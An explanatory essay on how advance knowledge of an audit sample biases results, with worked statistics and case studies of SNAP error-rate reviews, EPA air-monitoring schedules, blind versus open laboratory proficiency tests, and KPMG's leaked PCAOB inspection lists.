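# Audit samples when the audited party knows in advance what will be checked

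## What an audit sample can prove, and what advance knowledge changes

Audit sampling means checking some of the items in a large collection to judge the whole. Accountants sample a company's invoices, benefit agencies sample their case files, and environmental regulators in effect do the same when they measure the air only on some days. The method relies on probability theory and on the assumption that the checked items were treated the same way as the unchecked ones. No calculation on the sample can confirm that assumption. It can fail when the audited party (the person, firm, agency or system whose work the auditor checks) learns beforehand which items the auditor will look at. The party may commit fraud, or it may honestly take more care with those items than with the rest.

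*ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2009), which Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB) based on the international standard, defines the population as all the data that the auditor draws a sample from and wants to reach conclusions about. Auditors sample the population when they have no quicker way to find out what is true. *Statistical Audit Sampling with R* (Derks, 2023) points out that a computer can match every payment to a payment order, but somebody still has to confirm that the orders are valid.

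Suppose an office decided 10,000 applications in a year and got 800 of them wrong, which is 8 percent, but nobody knows that figure. Rereading every file would take months, so an auditor has a computer pick 200 files at random, with the same chance for every file. She checks each file in this audit sample against the rules, and the share that fails is the sample's error rate. On average, a sample like this contains 16 wrongly decided files. A particular sample may contain 11 or 22, though about three in four contain between 12 and 20.

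Extrapolation uses the errors found in a sample to estimate the errors in the whole population. If 16 of 200 sampled items are wrong, the estimate for a population of 10,000 is 800. The same method works for amounts of money. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, gives an example in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*. An auditor checks every twentieth item in a population of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000 in those 50 items, so the auditor projects $60,000 for the whole population.

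The estimate needs a margin. A 95% confidence interval is a range that the auditor computes from a random sample by a method that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the draw. For 16 errors in 200 it runs from 5.0 to 12.6 percent. The intervals in this example come from Wilson's formula, which copes well with small numbers of errors. With p̂ for the sample's error rate, n for the number of items in the sample and z = 1.96, the two ends are

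(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The 95 percent figure describes the method, and it holds only if the draw was random and nobody changed the items between the draw and the check.

Many audits need only a pass or a fail. In an example from the PCAOB standard, an auditor who can tolerate an error rate of 5 percent checks 60 items and finds no errors. She may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5 percent is acceptably low, because if 5 percent of the population were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 good items in a row would be 0.95 to the power 60, or about 4.6 percent.

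### Sampling error and bias

Even a fairly drawn sample can mislead by chance. This is sampling error, and the auditor can reduce it by checking more files. Checking four times as many roughly halves the width of the interval, and checking 2,000 instead of 200 narrows it to between 6.9 and 9.3 percent. Bias is a tendency to miss in the same direction each time a sample is drawn, and checking more files does not reduce it. Auditing standards make nearly the same distinction between "sampling risk" and "nonsampling risk". Nonsampling risk remains even if the auditor examines every transaction, because she may use the wrong procedure or fail to recognise a misstatement.

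A large biased sample is more misleading than a small biased one because its narrow confidence interval looks authoritative. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the official count of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. One survey recruited through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high, with intervals too small to see on a chart. Another survey used a panel of about 1,000 people recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, and its intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. For April 2021, the Facebook survey's 250,000 responses gave a less accurate estimate than a simple random sample of 10 people would be expected to give. *Statistical paradises and paradoxes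 in big data (I)* (Meng, 2018) had already named this problem the Big Data Paradox.

The bias in the vaccine surveys came from who answered, not from a leak. A leak produces the same kind of error, even if the auditor draws the sample perfectly, because the bias enters afterwards.

### Three ways in which a leak biases the sample

The audited party has advance knowledge if it knows which items the auditor will check while it can still change those items or the sample. It can then repair the sampled items, swap or remove them, or handle them more carefully than the others.

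Repair is the most direct response. SNAP, the US food-aid programme, is an unusually well documented example. The states that administer it draw a random sample of cases each year, look for wrong payments and report the results to the federal Food and Nutrition Service, which rechecks a smaller number. States earn bonuses for low error rates and face penalties for high ones. The US Department of Agriculture's Office of Inspector General visited eight states for its 2015 audit *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate* and found that consultants or review committees in all of them had worked on sampled cases to reduce the errors. One reviewer who had found an overpayment went back to the recipient and found unclaimed prescription costs that offset part of it. Another averaged in extra pay cheques until an error of $91 became $74. Neither the sampled cases that looked correct nor the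 millions of cases outside the sample got this second look.

In one state, this work reduced the reported error rate from 3.86 to 3.45 percent. A committee then reduced a rate of 3.45 percent, evidently the same state's, to 2.91 percent. These figures are reliable because they come from the state's own papers. The same audit also found a larger drop, which should be treated with more caution. In seven states, the reported rate fell by an average of 55 percent between the year before they hired a consultant and the year after. The Food and Nutrition Service objected that the audit had not documented other possible causes. The USDA Office of Inspector General conceded that other factors may have contributed, but it found no evidence that better training or computer systems explained such sudden drops.

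The federal agency came to agree with much of this diagnosis. Its memo *SNAP QC Update* counts any extra scrutiny of error cases after the random draw as bias, and reports biased procedures in all eight states that the agency inspected between April and December 2015. The agency had picked those states because their data looked risky, so they do not represent all fifty. Harden, the department's assistant inspector general for audit, told a Senate committee that nobody could have confidence in the reported rate. The department suspended error-rate reporting for fiscal years 2015 and 2016 (USDA Food and Nutrition Service, 2018). The last national rate before the gap was 3.66 percent, for fiscal 2014 (Congressional Research Service, 2018). *Payment Error Rates*, from APHSA, an association of state human-services agencies, lists rates of 7.36 percent for fiscal 2019 and 11.54 percent for fiscal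 2022. Some of that rise may reflect the removal of bias, but the pandemic and rule changes fell in the same years, so the difference does not show how large the old bias was.

Swapping and removal change which sampled items reach the auditor without changing the items themselves. A party might exchange a bad file for a good one, report a file as lost, or find a reason why it should not count. In US air monitoring, local agencies run the monitors and can report a missing value with a code that explains it. An agency that expects high pollution on a particular day can schedule maintenance for that day. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) presents a statistical test of whether the timing of shutdowns coincides with expected bad air. The air-quality office of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a preliminary check in 2022 and found that,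 across the whole network, high-pollution days were no more likely than other days to be missing. They were more likely to be missing at 79 of 1,343 sites for fine particles and 36 of 1,536 for ozone.

An audited party that knows the sample before doing the work can do the sampled part better than the rest, without tampering with any record. Many US air monitors collect particles on a filter and run only one day in three or one day in six, and for years the EPA posted the schedule on its website. Here the population is all days, and the sample is the monitored days. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings, which cover every day, and found significantly worse air on the days when one-in-six monitors were off. The average difference was only 1.6 percent, but it rose above 7 percent where a county was close to breaching the legal standard and almost vanished where the air had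 recently been good. The pattern stopped around monitors that were permanently retired, which makes a quirk of weather or of the calendar a poor explanation.

A later official study partly supports Zou's finding. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) compared monitored and unmonitored days from 2014 to 2020 and found particle levels about 9 percent higher on unmonitored days near one-in-three monitors. Its result for one-in-six monitors, which Zou had studied, was inconclusive. It also found a gap of about 4 percent near monitors that are meant to run every day. Those monitors have no published days off, so polluters following a calendar cannot have caused that gap. Something else, perhaps agencies switching monitors off at convenient times, must have affected at least some of the data. The model had a single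 explanatory variable and did not exclude wildfires. The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share them with the inspectors. Zou's study is better evidence that someone was acting on the calendar.

### The arithmetic of a leak

A short formula covers the case of repair. Let p be the true error rate, k the share of sampled items that the audited party knows in advance, and r the share of the errors in those known items that it repairs before the check. The part of the sample that stayed unknown still fails at the rate p. The known part fails at the rate p(1 − r). Weighting the two parts by their sizes, 1 − k and k, gives

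E(sample error rate) = p(1 − kr)

where E stands for the average over many draws. The formula assumes that known items are no better and no worse than the rest of the sample before the repairs start.

If the staff of the office with 10,000 files obtain the whole list of 200, then k = 1, and if they find and fix three quarters of the errors on it, then r = 0.75. The auditor should then expect 4 wrong files in her sample instead of 16, an error rate of 2 percent. Only 12 files in the population have changed, so 788 of the 10,000, or 7.88 percent, are still wrong.

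| Audit sample | Expected errors | Sample error rate | 95% interval | Population still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 files, none known | 16 | 8% | 5.0% to 12.6% | 8% |
| 200 files, all known | 4 | 2% | 0.8% to 5.0% | 7.88% |
| 2,000 files, none known | 160 | 8% | 6.9% to 9.3% | 8% |
| 2,000 files, all known | 40 | 2% | 1.5% to 2.7% | 6.8% |

The formula does not include the number of files in the sample, so an auditor who responds to doubts about the leaked 200 by taking a leaked 2,000 gets the same 2 percent, with an interval less than a third as wide, as the bottom row shows. The larger leak prompts the staff to repair 120 files, which leaves the office slightly better off, but the interval still ends far below the true rate. The 95 percent interval from the leaked 200 would contain the true rate in only about 2 of 100 repetitions.

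Advance knowledge distorts pass-or-fail tests just as much. If the true error rate is 8 percent, a random sample of 60 items that the staff don't know in advance has a less than 1 percent chance of containing no errors. If the staff know all 60 items and fix three quarters of the errors in them, that chance rises to about 30 percent.

It takes very little to do this damage. Bradley and colleagues split the error of any sample average exactly into three factors:

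sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the size of the sample, σ measures how much the items vary, and ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and having the property in question. In a random sample, ρ varies around zero. For the leaked 200, the square root is 7 and σ is about 0.27, so a correlation of −0.03 is enough to make a rate of 7.88 percent appear as 2 percent. By the same calculation, the 200 leaked files give an estimate no more accurate than about 20 unleaked files would.

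The other routes need small adjustments. If the staff remove 12 wrong files instead of repairing them, the auditor sees 4 errors among 188 files, or 2.1 percent. If they replace each one with a correct file, she sees 2 percent again, but the population has not improved. If the leak comes before the work is done, r is the share of errors that extra care prevents. r can be negative when a party, such as an opponent in a lawsuit, gains from a high error rate and so has a motive to raise it.

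The formula can also be worked backwards to give rough estimates for real cases. In the state whose food-aid error rate seems to have fallen from 3.86 to 2.91 percent, the reduction was about a quarter. The state's own reviewers handled every sampled case, so k was 1 and r was about 0.25, counting errors in dollars. The effect was much smaller than in the office example, but it still lowered the measured rate by almost a percentage point.

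### What an auditor can rescue

Suppose the staff learned of only 25 of the 200 files. The auditor can set those aside and analyse the other 175, in which she expects 14 errors. That again gives 8 percent, with an interval from 4.8 to 13.0 percent, only slightly wider than the full sample would give. The calculation is valid only under certain conditions, which she must establish with evidence from outside the sample. She must know exactly which files leaked, the staff must not have guessed any others, and the leak must not have depended on which files were wrong. If an insider passed on the files that looked suspicious, and these included 12 of the 16 wrong ones, the remaining 175 contain 4 errors and show 2.3 percent, which is nearly as misleading as the full leak. A leak that depended on some visible trait is easier to handle. If it covered only the largest accounts, the remaining files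 are still a fair sample, but only of the smaller accounts.

Where those conditions are in doubt, the auditor can count every known item as an error. With 25 known files and 14 errors among the others, the worst-case figure is 39 out of 200, or 19.5 percent. This figure holds whatever the staff did with the 25, provided that the auditor still has her original list and can tell which items on it leaked. Ordinary sampling error raises the upper end of the interval to about 25.5 percent. If the office would be acceptable even at that rate, the leak does not matter. The method quickly becomes less informative as the leak grows. With 100 known files the worst case is 54 percent, and with all 200 it is 100 percent.

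Auditing standards already use this logic for items that an auditor cannot test, for instance because documents are missing. Under the AUASB standard, she must treat such an item as an error if no alternative check works. Under the US standard, she ordinarily does the same in tests of controls, but for amounts of money she may leave an item unexamined only if treating it as misstated would not change her evaluation. The rule also discourages the audited party from losing a bad file, since doing so no longer helps. In an interview with Resources, Zou described a strict variant used in the federal Acid Rain Program for power plants. When too many readings are missing, the EPA fills each gap with the highest value of the past several days or so. Plants therefore have a strong reason to keep their monitors running, and their data are very complete.

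The remaining remedy is to draw a new random sample from files that the staff do not know she will check. The 9,800 files outside the leaked sample contain 784 errors, so 200 of them should again show about 16. This gives her an estimate to replace the spoiled one. The US audit regulator did this when it inspected different KPMG audits after the firm had obtained its list. Comparing the two samples also measures the effect of the leak. If the error rate is 8 percent in the new sample and 2 percent in the leaked one, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 2 to 10 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and 1 − 2/8 recovers the kr of 0.75. This comparison will not detect a small leak. With 25 known files, the leaked sample averages 7.25 percent, and a new sample of 200 is too small to distinguish that from 8 percent.

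Rechecking the same items does little to correct for advance knowledge of the sample. In the food-aid system, federal reviewers rechecked some of the cases that the states had already worked on, and for years they missed the problem. A recheck can catch a reviewer who misapplied the rules, but it cannot show how the sampled cases would have looked if the states had treated them like all the others.

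### When a leak does no harm, and when an auditor should announce a check

Advance knowledge is harmless when nothing that matters can still change. If the office has sealed its files and an outsider holds a copy, the staff can safely see the list of 200. For the same reason, some audits draw the sample only after the results are fixed, as in a well-run check of an election count. The items, the list of which items are in the sample, and the judgement on each one all have to be fixed. When the states reviewed their food-aid cases, the money had long since gone out and reviewers could not change the original payment decision, but they could still change the finding.

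Correcting an error after the auditor has counted it helps the household get the right amount and leaves the estimate sound. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service describes how states correct the errors that a review finds, by recovering overpayments and paying households what they were underpaid.

Auditors also want people to have one kind of advance knowledge. An office that knows somebody will check 200 of its files, but not which ones, has a reason to take more care with all of them. Suppose that the announcement alone halves the error rate, from 8 percent to 4. An honest sample will then show about 4 percent, which is the true rate. The announcement reduces errors without distorting the measurement because the extra care falls on checked and unchecked files alike. If the office is given the list, all of the extra care goes to those 200 files. The audit then deters errors in only 2 percent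 of the population, and the measurement is wrong for the rest.

The EPA had given polluters the list in this sense by publishing its air-monitoring calendar, though it did so for a practical reason. A technician has to visit each site to collect the filter, and fixed days keep the cost down. Industry representatives told the EPA that rearranging production around the monitors would not be profitable. That may be true for many plants, but Zou's study suggested that a maker of wood products can shift its schedule far more easily than an electric utility can. In December 2024 the EPA agreed to stop posting future calendars and to give them instead to state, local and tribal agencies, and to others who need them. Local agencies will therefore still have the calendar, and they have their own reasons to want clean readings and can turn the monitors off. As long as the schedule stays at one day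 in three, anyone who learns of a single monitoring day can also work out the next.

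## Laboratories that know which specimens are tests

Zou had to infer air quality from satellite readings when the monitors were off. Medical laboratories allow a more direct comparison. A researcher can split one specimen in two, then send one half labelled as a test and the other under an invented patient's name. If laboratories make more mistakes on the half with the patient's name, the difference isn't due to the specimen. Several groups have run versions of this experiment since the 1970s.

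### Why a labelled specimen gets extra care

In proficiency testing, an outside organisation sends laboratories specimens whose contents it knows and grades their answers. Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), a US clinical laboratory generally gets five specimens for each kind of test, three times a year, and with few exceptions the pass mark is 80 percent (Peterson and Gaensslen, 2001, *Developing Criteria for Model External DNA Proficiency Testing*). A laboratory that fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, can lose its certification for that kind of test.

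The population is every specimen the laboratory handles. The test specimens are the audit sample, although they only stand in for patients' specimens and aren't drawn from that population. Most programmes use open tests, which arrive clearly labelled as tests on a schedule announced in advance. The staff don't know the right answers, but they know every item in the sample. In the formula for a leak, k is 1, and r is the share of errors that extra care prevents. In a blind test, the specimen looks like ordinary work.

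CLIA requires laboratories to sign a statement that they gave the test specimens no special treatment. In a 1988 survey, which Peterson and Gaensslen summarise, Cembrowski and Vanderlinde asked laboratories how they handled these specimens. Some ran the specimen several times or gave it to a designated analyst. Others ran it straight after calibrating the instrument, or waited until the equipment was working at its best. A conscientious technician might do any of these things without considering it cheating. Another study found that doctors' office laboratories in one small area colluded by comparing answers before they reported them.

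Running a specimen several times and reporting the average is especially effective because random errors partly cancel out. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* calls this the averaging problem. It is a problem because laboratories typically run a real specimen only once. The paper also mentions what it describes as anecdotal evidence of laboratories stopping all other work to concentrate on the test.

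### Drug screening in the 1970s and 1980s

The first comparisons involved urine tests for drugs. *Comparison of laboratory performance with blind and mail-distributed proficiency testing samples* (LaMotte, Guerrant and colleagues, 1977) describes trials in 1973 and 1975 that used urine prepared to resemble that of drug users. Hospital administrators and officials of methadone centres sent it to their usual laboratories as if it came from patients. The same laboratories received identical samples by post, labelled as tests, as part of the regular testing programme of the Center for Disease Control (CDC). Peterson and Gaensslen report that the laboratories found a larger share of the drugs in the labelled samples wherever the data allowed a comparison.

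Between 1973 and 1981, the CDC sent 100 disguised specimens a year to each of 13 laboratories, which together served 262 methadone treatment facilities. Hansen, Caudill and Boone published the results in 1985. The best laboratory missed 11 percent of the barbiturates and the worst missed 94 percent. From 1979 to 1981, the laboratories consistently gave fewer correct answers and missed more drugs on the disguised specimens than on the CDC's open tests. Results on the disguised specimens did not improve significantly over the whole period, although the available methods did. A laboratory that passes its open tests won't learn from them that its routine work is poor.

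Mason's 1981 review reports the sharpest contrast: in CDC data from 1973 to 1980, laboratories answered 36 to 60 percent of blind tests correctly, but 100 percent of those that were mailed or given during an inspector's visit. These figures probably overlap with those of Hansen and colleagues, so the two publications are not independent evidence. Boone and colleagues (1982) looked beyond drugs of abuse to blood lead and routine blood chemistry, and found that blind scores were 27 percentage points below the average for mailed tests.

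*Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (Davis, Hawks and Blanke, 1988) reports a pilot study of 50 volunteer commercial laboratories. The researchers spiked some clean urine with drugs at concentrations typical of casual use, left the rest clean, and submitted samples both openly and blind. The laboratories again missed more drugs in the blind samples, though the researchers warned of significant difficulties in comparing the two sets of results.

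When a client orders a drug screen without specifying the method, Peterson and Gaensslen note, the laboratory may choose a cheaper test, which may be less sensitive. Some of the gap between blind and open results may therefore come from the test used rather than the technician's care. The blind figure is still the relevant one for estimating the routine error rate, because real patients get the cheaper test too.

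### Fungi and blood lead

A comparison from New York State covered more laboratories but is harder to interpret. *Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing* (Reilly, 1999) examined how 188 laboratories identified fungi in the state's open tests between 1982 and 1994, and compared these answers with identifications of the same fungi that 88 of the laboratories had made from patients' specimens in routine work. Error rates were similar for the yeast *Candida albicans* but significantly higher in routine work for *Candida tropicalis*, *Candida glabrata* and other common disease-causing fungi. However, the open tests used ideal examples of each species, grown under the best conditions, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of knowing that a specimen is a test from the effect of the specimen being easier to identify.

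The blood-lead study avoids that problem. For *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (2001), Parsons, Reilly and colleagues sent portions of the same blood to as many as 42 certified laboratories, both as labelled tests and disguised as patients' specimens. A result was acceptable if it was within 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10 percent of the target, whichever was larger. For a target of 20, the acceptable range was 16 to 24. The laboratories gave unacceptable results for 4.5 percent of the labelled specimens and 17.7 percent of the disguised ones. By the formula, r was about 0.75, as in the invented office.

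A laboratory could produce much of this gap with little extra effort, by running each labelled specimen twice and reporting the average. If its errors were purely random and normally distributed, and 17.7 percent of its single readings fell outside the limits, the average of two readings would fall outside them only about 5.6 percent of the time. Real errors do not fit this model exactly, so the actual reduction could differ.

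Parsons and colleagues concluded that about 60 percent of laboratories make special efforts on labelled specimens, but that in most cases the differences are clinically insignificant. That is reassuring about most patients' results, but open tests can still miss weak laboratories. In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories did significantly worse on blind specimens, and 7 of the 22 passed the open tests but scored below 80 percent on the blind ones. The grading rules make such weaknesses easy to miss. If errors are independent, a laboratory that gets 17.7 percent of specimens wrong will fail about 22 percent of five-specimen rounds, compared with about 2 percent for a laboratory that gets 4.5 percent wrong.

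### Laboratories that did nearly as well blind

Other studies found only a small gap between labelled and disguised samples. In 1987 the American Association for Clinical Chemistry sent laboratories labelled urine samples to test for five drugs, and Frings, White and Battaglia reported an accuracy of 99.2 percent. Critics objected that the laboratories had known about the test, so the association repeated it in 1989 with disguised samples at 31 laboratories. Accuracy was 97 percent, and no laboratory reported a drug that was not there. The rate of missed drugs nearly tripled, from 0.8 to 2.36 percent, but was still far below the rates in the CDC's studies.

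Laboratories did even better at HIV testing. Damato and colleagues evaluated laboratories that worked for the US Army and found 4 errors in 1,098 blind samples and none in the open ones. Schalla and colleagues (1996) split real specimens and sent each laboratory one part as a patient's sample and another as a labelled test. The CDC analysed a third part as a reference. Of 6,967 pairs, the laboratories got only the blind part wrong in 14, only the open part in 9 and both in 2. If labelling made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 9 would occur by chance about 40 percent of the time.

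Peterson and Gaensslen suggest that better technology and higher standards narrowed the gap from the late 1980s. That is probably part of the explanation, but a study's date does not fully account for its result. Davis and colleagues found a problem only a year before the AACC reported good results, and the blood-lead gap was still large in 2001. Glenn and Hathaway's earlier hospital study (1979) had found open and blind measurements comparable in routine chemistry. The substance and its concentration also matter. A careful technician has more chance to do better than a hurried one when a drug is near the limit of detection. Some of the studies may also have been too small to detect a difference.

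The routine error rate explains much of the remaining variation. The leak formula gives an expected gap of p × r between blind and open error rates, where p is the routine error rate. The table applies this formula to five comparisons and assumes that labelling caused the whole gap. That assumption is least certain for the AACC tests because they took place two years apart.

| Comparison | Blind error rate | Open error rate | Gap in percentage points | r |
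|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in urine, CDC data in Mason's review | 40% to 64% | 0% | 40 to 64 | 1.00 |
| Blood lead, Parsons and colleagues | 17.7% | 4.5% | 13.2 | 0.75 |
| Drugs in urine, AACC (missed drugs only) | 2.36% | 0.8% | 1.6 | 0.66 |
| HIV, US Army | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| HIV, split specimens | 0.23% | 0.16% | 0.07 | 0.31 |

The gap ranges from less than a tenth of a percentage point to more than 60 points, while r is two thirds or more in four of the five rows. Good laboratories have a small gap mainly because they make few errors in routine work, so extra care has little to prevent. An open test cannot identify these laboratories. The CDC's drug-screening laboratories and the Army's HIV laboratories both had perfect open scores, but in routine work the drug-screening laboratories got about half of the specimens wrong and the HIV laboratories got one in 275 wrong.

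### Disguised specimens and what they cost

The obvious remedy is to put disguised specimens into the ordinary workflow, so that staff cannot give them special treatment. This also tests more of the laboratory's work, since an open test mostly measures the chemical analysis, and errors can also occur before or after it. Glenn and Hathaway's blind specimens, for example, exposed clerical errors, lost reports and mislabelled samples. Like any undisclosed sample, blind specimens also encourage staff to take care with the other specimens.

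Forensic DNA laboratories had excellent scores in the 1990s on open tests, which they knew were tests. On two of these in 1998, more than 99 percent of their conclusions were correct. Congress had already asked for a stronger check in the DNA Identification Act of 1994, which required the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, to establish whether blind testing by outsiders was feasible. Peterson and Gaensslen ran the trials that followed.

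Researchers invented crimes, manufactured the evidence and had police agencies submit it as real casework. In the first ten tests, one laboratory recognised the case as a test, another case got stuck in a backlog, and a misunderstanding between the researchers and the police stopped a third. Five harder cases followed, each centred on a pair of trousers stained with the blood of both an invented victim and an invented suspect. The analysts had to decide which stains to examine.

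The results that came back were all accurate. This is only weak evidence of a low error rate, because the laboratories had agreed in advance to be possible targets and there were few trials. Even if all fifteen cases had come back correct, an error rate of 18 percent would produce that result about one time in twenty. The trials were mainly meant to find out whether blind testing was feasible, and they showed that it was, though with drawbacks.

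Peterson and Gaensslen estimated that a blind test would cost between 7 and 50 times as much as an open one. One test a year for each of about 150 DNA laboratories would cost between $220,000 and $1.51 million, or very roughly $1,500 to $10,000 per test. Much of the difficulty is in making a fake case convincing, which requires case reports and a documented chain of custody. Analysts may notice that a specimen looks manufactured, or become suspicious if somebody presses for a quick result. Invented cases can also put false DNA profiles into the national database, and they require police officers to deceive the laboratories they work with.

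The cost also limits what blind tests can establish in court. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended in 1992 that DNA laboratories continually estimate their error rates by blind testing. It reversed its position in 1996, partly because an accurate estimate would require an unrealistic number of tests. To show with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below 1 percent, a laboratory would have to complete 299 blind cases without a mistake. At the prices above, that would cost roughly $440,000 to $3 million. Far fewer tests can expose an error rate as high as those in the early drug studies.

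The project's advisory panel recommended postponing a national blind programme. It was more interested in having outsiders recheck a random selection of finished cases, which is simpler and needs no deception. The laboratory can't give those cases extra care because they are selected after it has finished work on them. A recheck does require that the evidence still exists, and more than 90 percent of the laboratories in the project's survey kept the original specimen, the extracted DNA or both. However, the reviewers don't know the true answer to a real case as they would for a manufactured one.

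### Blind testing in forensic laboratories today

Forensic laboratories have been slow to adopt blind testing. According to CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, a 2014 federal survey found that 97 percent of the country's 409 public forensic laboratories used some kind of proficiency test, but only 10 percent used blind ones. CSAFE adds that the 10 percent figure had held steady for a decade. Federal laboratories were far more likely to use blind tests than state and local ones. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Report of the Ombudsperson* (2024) still found that most forensic laboratories do not test blind, and that only about 26 percent of federal laboratories do.

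The Houston Forensic Science Center is the best-known local exception. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* traces its rise from a notorious failure of the city's earlier forensic work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how its quality staff studied how each section receives evidence, then created and submitted cases to match. The programme covers six sections, including toxicology, firearms and fingerprints, and runs alongside the open tests that accreditation requires. Creating the tests internally avoids some of the logistical problems and is easier than depending on outside agencies, but it also means that the laboratory grades its own performance on tests it designed.

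Examiners can spot a test before they open it if its packaging differs from that of real cases. *Blind testing in firearms*, a report on Houston's programme, notes that commercial proficiency tests differ from real cases in their packaging, paperwork and distribution. Examiners' attitudes may be less of an obstacle. *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners* surveyed 338 fingerprint examiners and found no particularly strong beliefs about blind tests. Examiners whose laboratories already used blind tests viewed them more favourably, although laboratories with willing staff may also have been quicker to adopt them.

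The next federal census of forensic laboratories may provide newer national figures. The Bureau of Justice Statistics planned to survey about 350 state and local laboratories between March and October 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *DOJ Revives Crime Lab Census* (2025).

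## The accounting firm that obtained its inspection list

KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, learned three times between 2015 and 2017 which of its audits the US regulator planned to inspect. Insiders who were supposed to keep the list secret leaked it, whereas clinical laboratories receive their labelled specimens openly, under known rules. The leaks did different amounts of damage because the audits were at a different stage each time.

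### What the regulator inspects

Every year, inspectors from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, review parts of some of a large accounting firm's audits. Here the firm is the audited party, the population is all its audits of listed companies, and the error rate is the share that fail inspection.

An audit fails if the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, even if the company's accounts are correct. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) explains that inspectors often can't tell whether the accounts are correct, because they have no direct access to the company's managers or books. They work from the company's public disclosures and whatever the auditor kept on file.

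An inspector sees little beyond the audit file, which accountants call the workpapers. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires the file to show what work the auditors did, who did it, who reviewed it and when. A firm that improves the file after signing the audit report can get a better inspection result without improving the audit that investors have already relied on.

The PCAOB keeps secret which audits it will inspect, and how it chooses them, until it notifies the firm. A firm that had the list early could work on those files, and a firm that knew the method could try to guess the list. KPMG attempted both, according to *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law. The order is the main official account of the case, and KPMG admitted the facts in it.

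### Three leaks in three years

KPMG had a strong motive to obtain the list. In the 2012 inspections, 34 percent of its inspected audits were deficient, and in the 2013 inspections, 23 of 50 were (46 percent). *Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss*, by McKenna, Pevzner and colleagues, reports a rate of 54 percent for 2014. The firm responded partly with ordinary measures, such as expanding its national office, the central department responsible for audit quality. It also hired people from the PCAOB.

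Brian Sweet had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected KPMG. When he left the PCAOB for KPMG in April 2015, he took the list of KPMG audits that it planned to inspect that year, the areas it would focus on, and its selection criteria. On his first day at KPMG, colleagues asked him over lunch about the inspections. Sweet later testified that David Middendorf, who ran audit quality work at the national office, told him the next day to remember where his paycheck came from. Within days Sweet had given the full list to his superior, Thomas Whittle. By then the PCAOB had told KPMG about fewer than half of those inspections.

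The 2015 list arrived after KPMG had locked the files of all but two of the audits, and the SEC found no sign that anyone changed any workpapers. But Whittle had Sweet tell some of the partners in charge why the regulator had picked their audits, so that they could prepare for the inspectors' questions. KPMG's training materials stressed the "best first answer", and the national office believed that good answers had a significant effect on whether inspectors found a deficiency. A well-prepared partner can still influence how an inspector judges the written evidence after the file is locked.

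Sweet also gave the PCAOB's selection criteria to an outside consultant KPMG had hired to predict the 2016 inspections. In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, an inspections leader at the PCAOB, learned that he had not been promoted. On 28 March he called Cynthia Holder, a friend and former colleague who now worked at KPMG, and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients on the 2016 inspection list. Eleven were banks or other financial companies, and he seems to have thought the other two were as well.

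KPMG had already issued its audit reports on all 13, but auditing standards then allowed a firm 45 days after each report to assemble the final file, and these audits were still within that period. That time was meant for administrative work, since auditors had to finish the audit before they signed the report. Middendorf, Whittle and another partner, David Britt, used it to have the files of seven of the banks reviewed again. All seven belonged to a national-office programme that monitored how KPMG's teams audited loan-loss allowances, the amounts banks set aside for loans they do not expect borrowers to repay. These allowances depend heavily on estimates, and inspectors had often criticised KPMG's work on them.

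To hide the purpose of the review, Britt told colleagues that it was routine work on all 35 banks in the programme. Over the next few weeks Sweet, Holder and others from the national office read the seven files and proposed revisions, and the audit teams decided which ones to adopt. The senior partners agreed to deal with the remaining names on the list themselves. Britt also asked a former member of his department to carry out a "stealth" review of one client's file.

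In January 2017 Wada passed on a preliminary list for that year, and in February he supplied what Holder took to be the final one, with 47 companies. These audits were still under way, so KPMG could improve the audits themselves as well as their documentation. It had already assigned extra national-office staff to two audits on the January list. When Sweet questioned what to do with the final list, Middendorf replied that it was "too good not to use". But one of the partners whom Sweet warned suspected that the firm had obtained confidential information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which informed the PCAOB. The SEC found that this happened before anyone could change the relevant workpapers.

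| Inspection year | What KPMG learned | Stage of the audits | What happened to the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The full list of planned inspections | Finished, with all but two files locked | No changes found |
| 2016 | 13 names | Finished, with files still open to editing | National office proposed revisions for seven banks |
| 2017 | A list of 47 names | Still under way | Leak discovered before the files changed |

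As far as the SEC could establish, the largest leaks changed the audit files least. In 2016 KPMG learned only 13 names, but it learned them in time to act on them.

### The ten replacement banks

The 2016 inspections went unusually well. Unlike in earlier years, the inspectors made no comments about the general loan-loss allowance, which covers a bank's loans as a group. They also applied the label "positive quality events" to two of the banks whose files Sweet had reviewed, meaning that the PCAOB wanted to learn why those audits were so good. According to the SEC, Whittle worried that deficiencies might return the next year if KPMG could not get another list, and that the firm would struggle to explain why.

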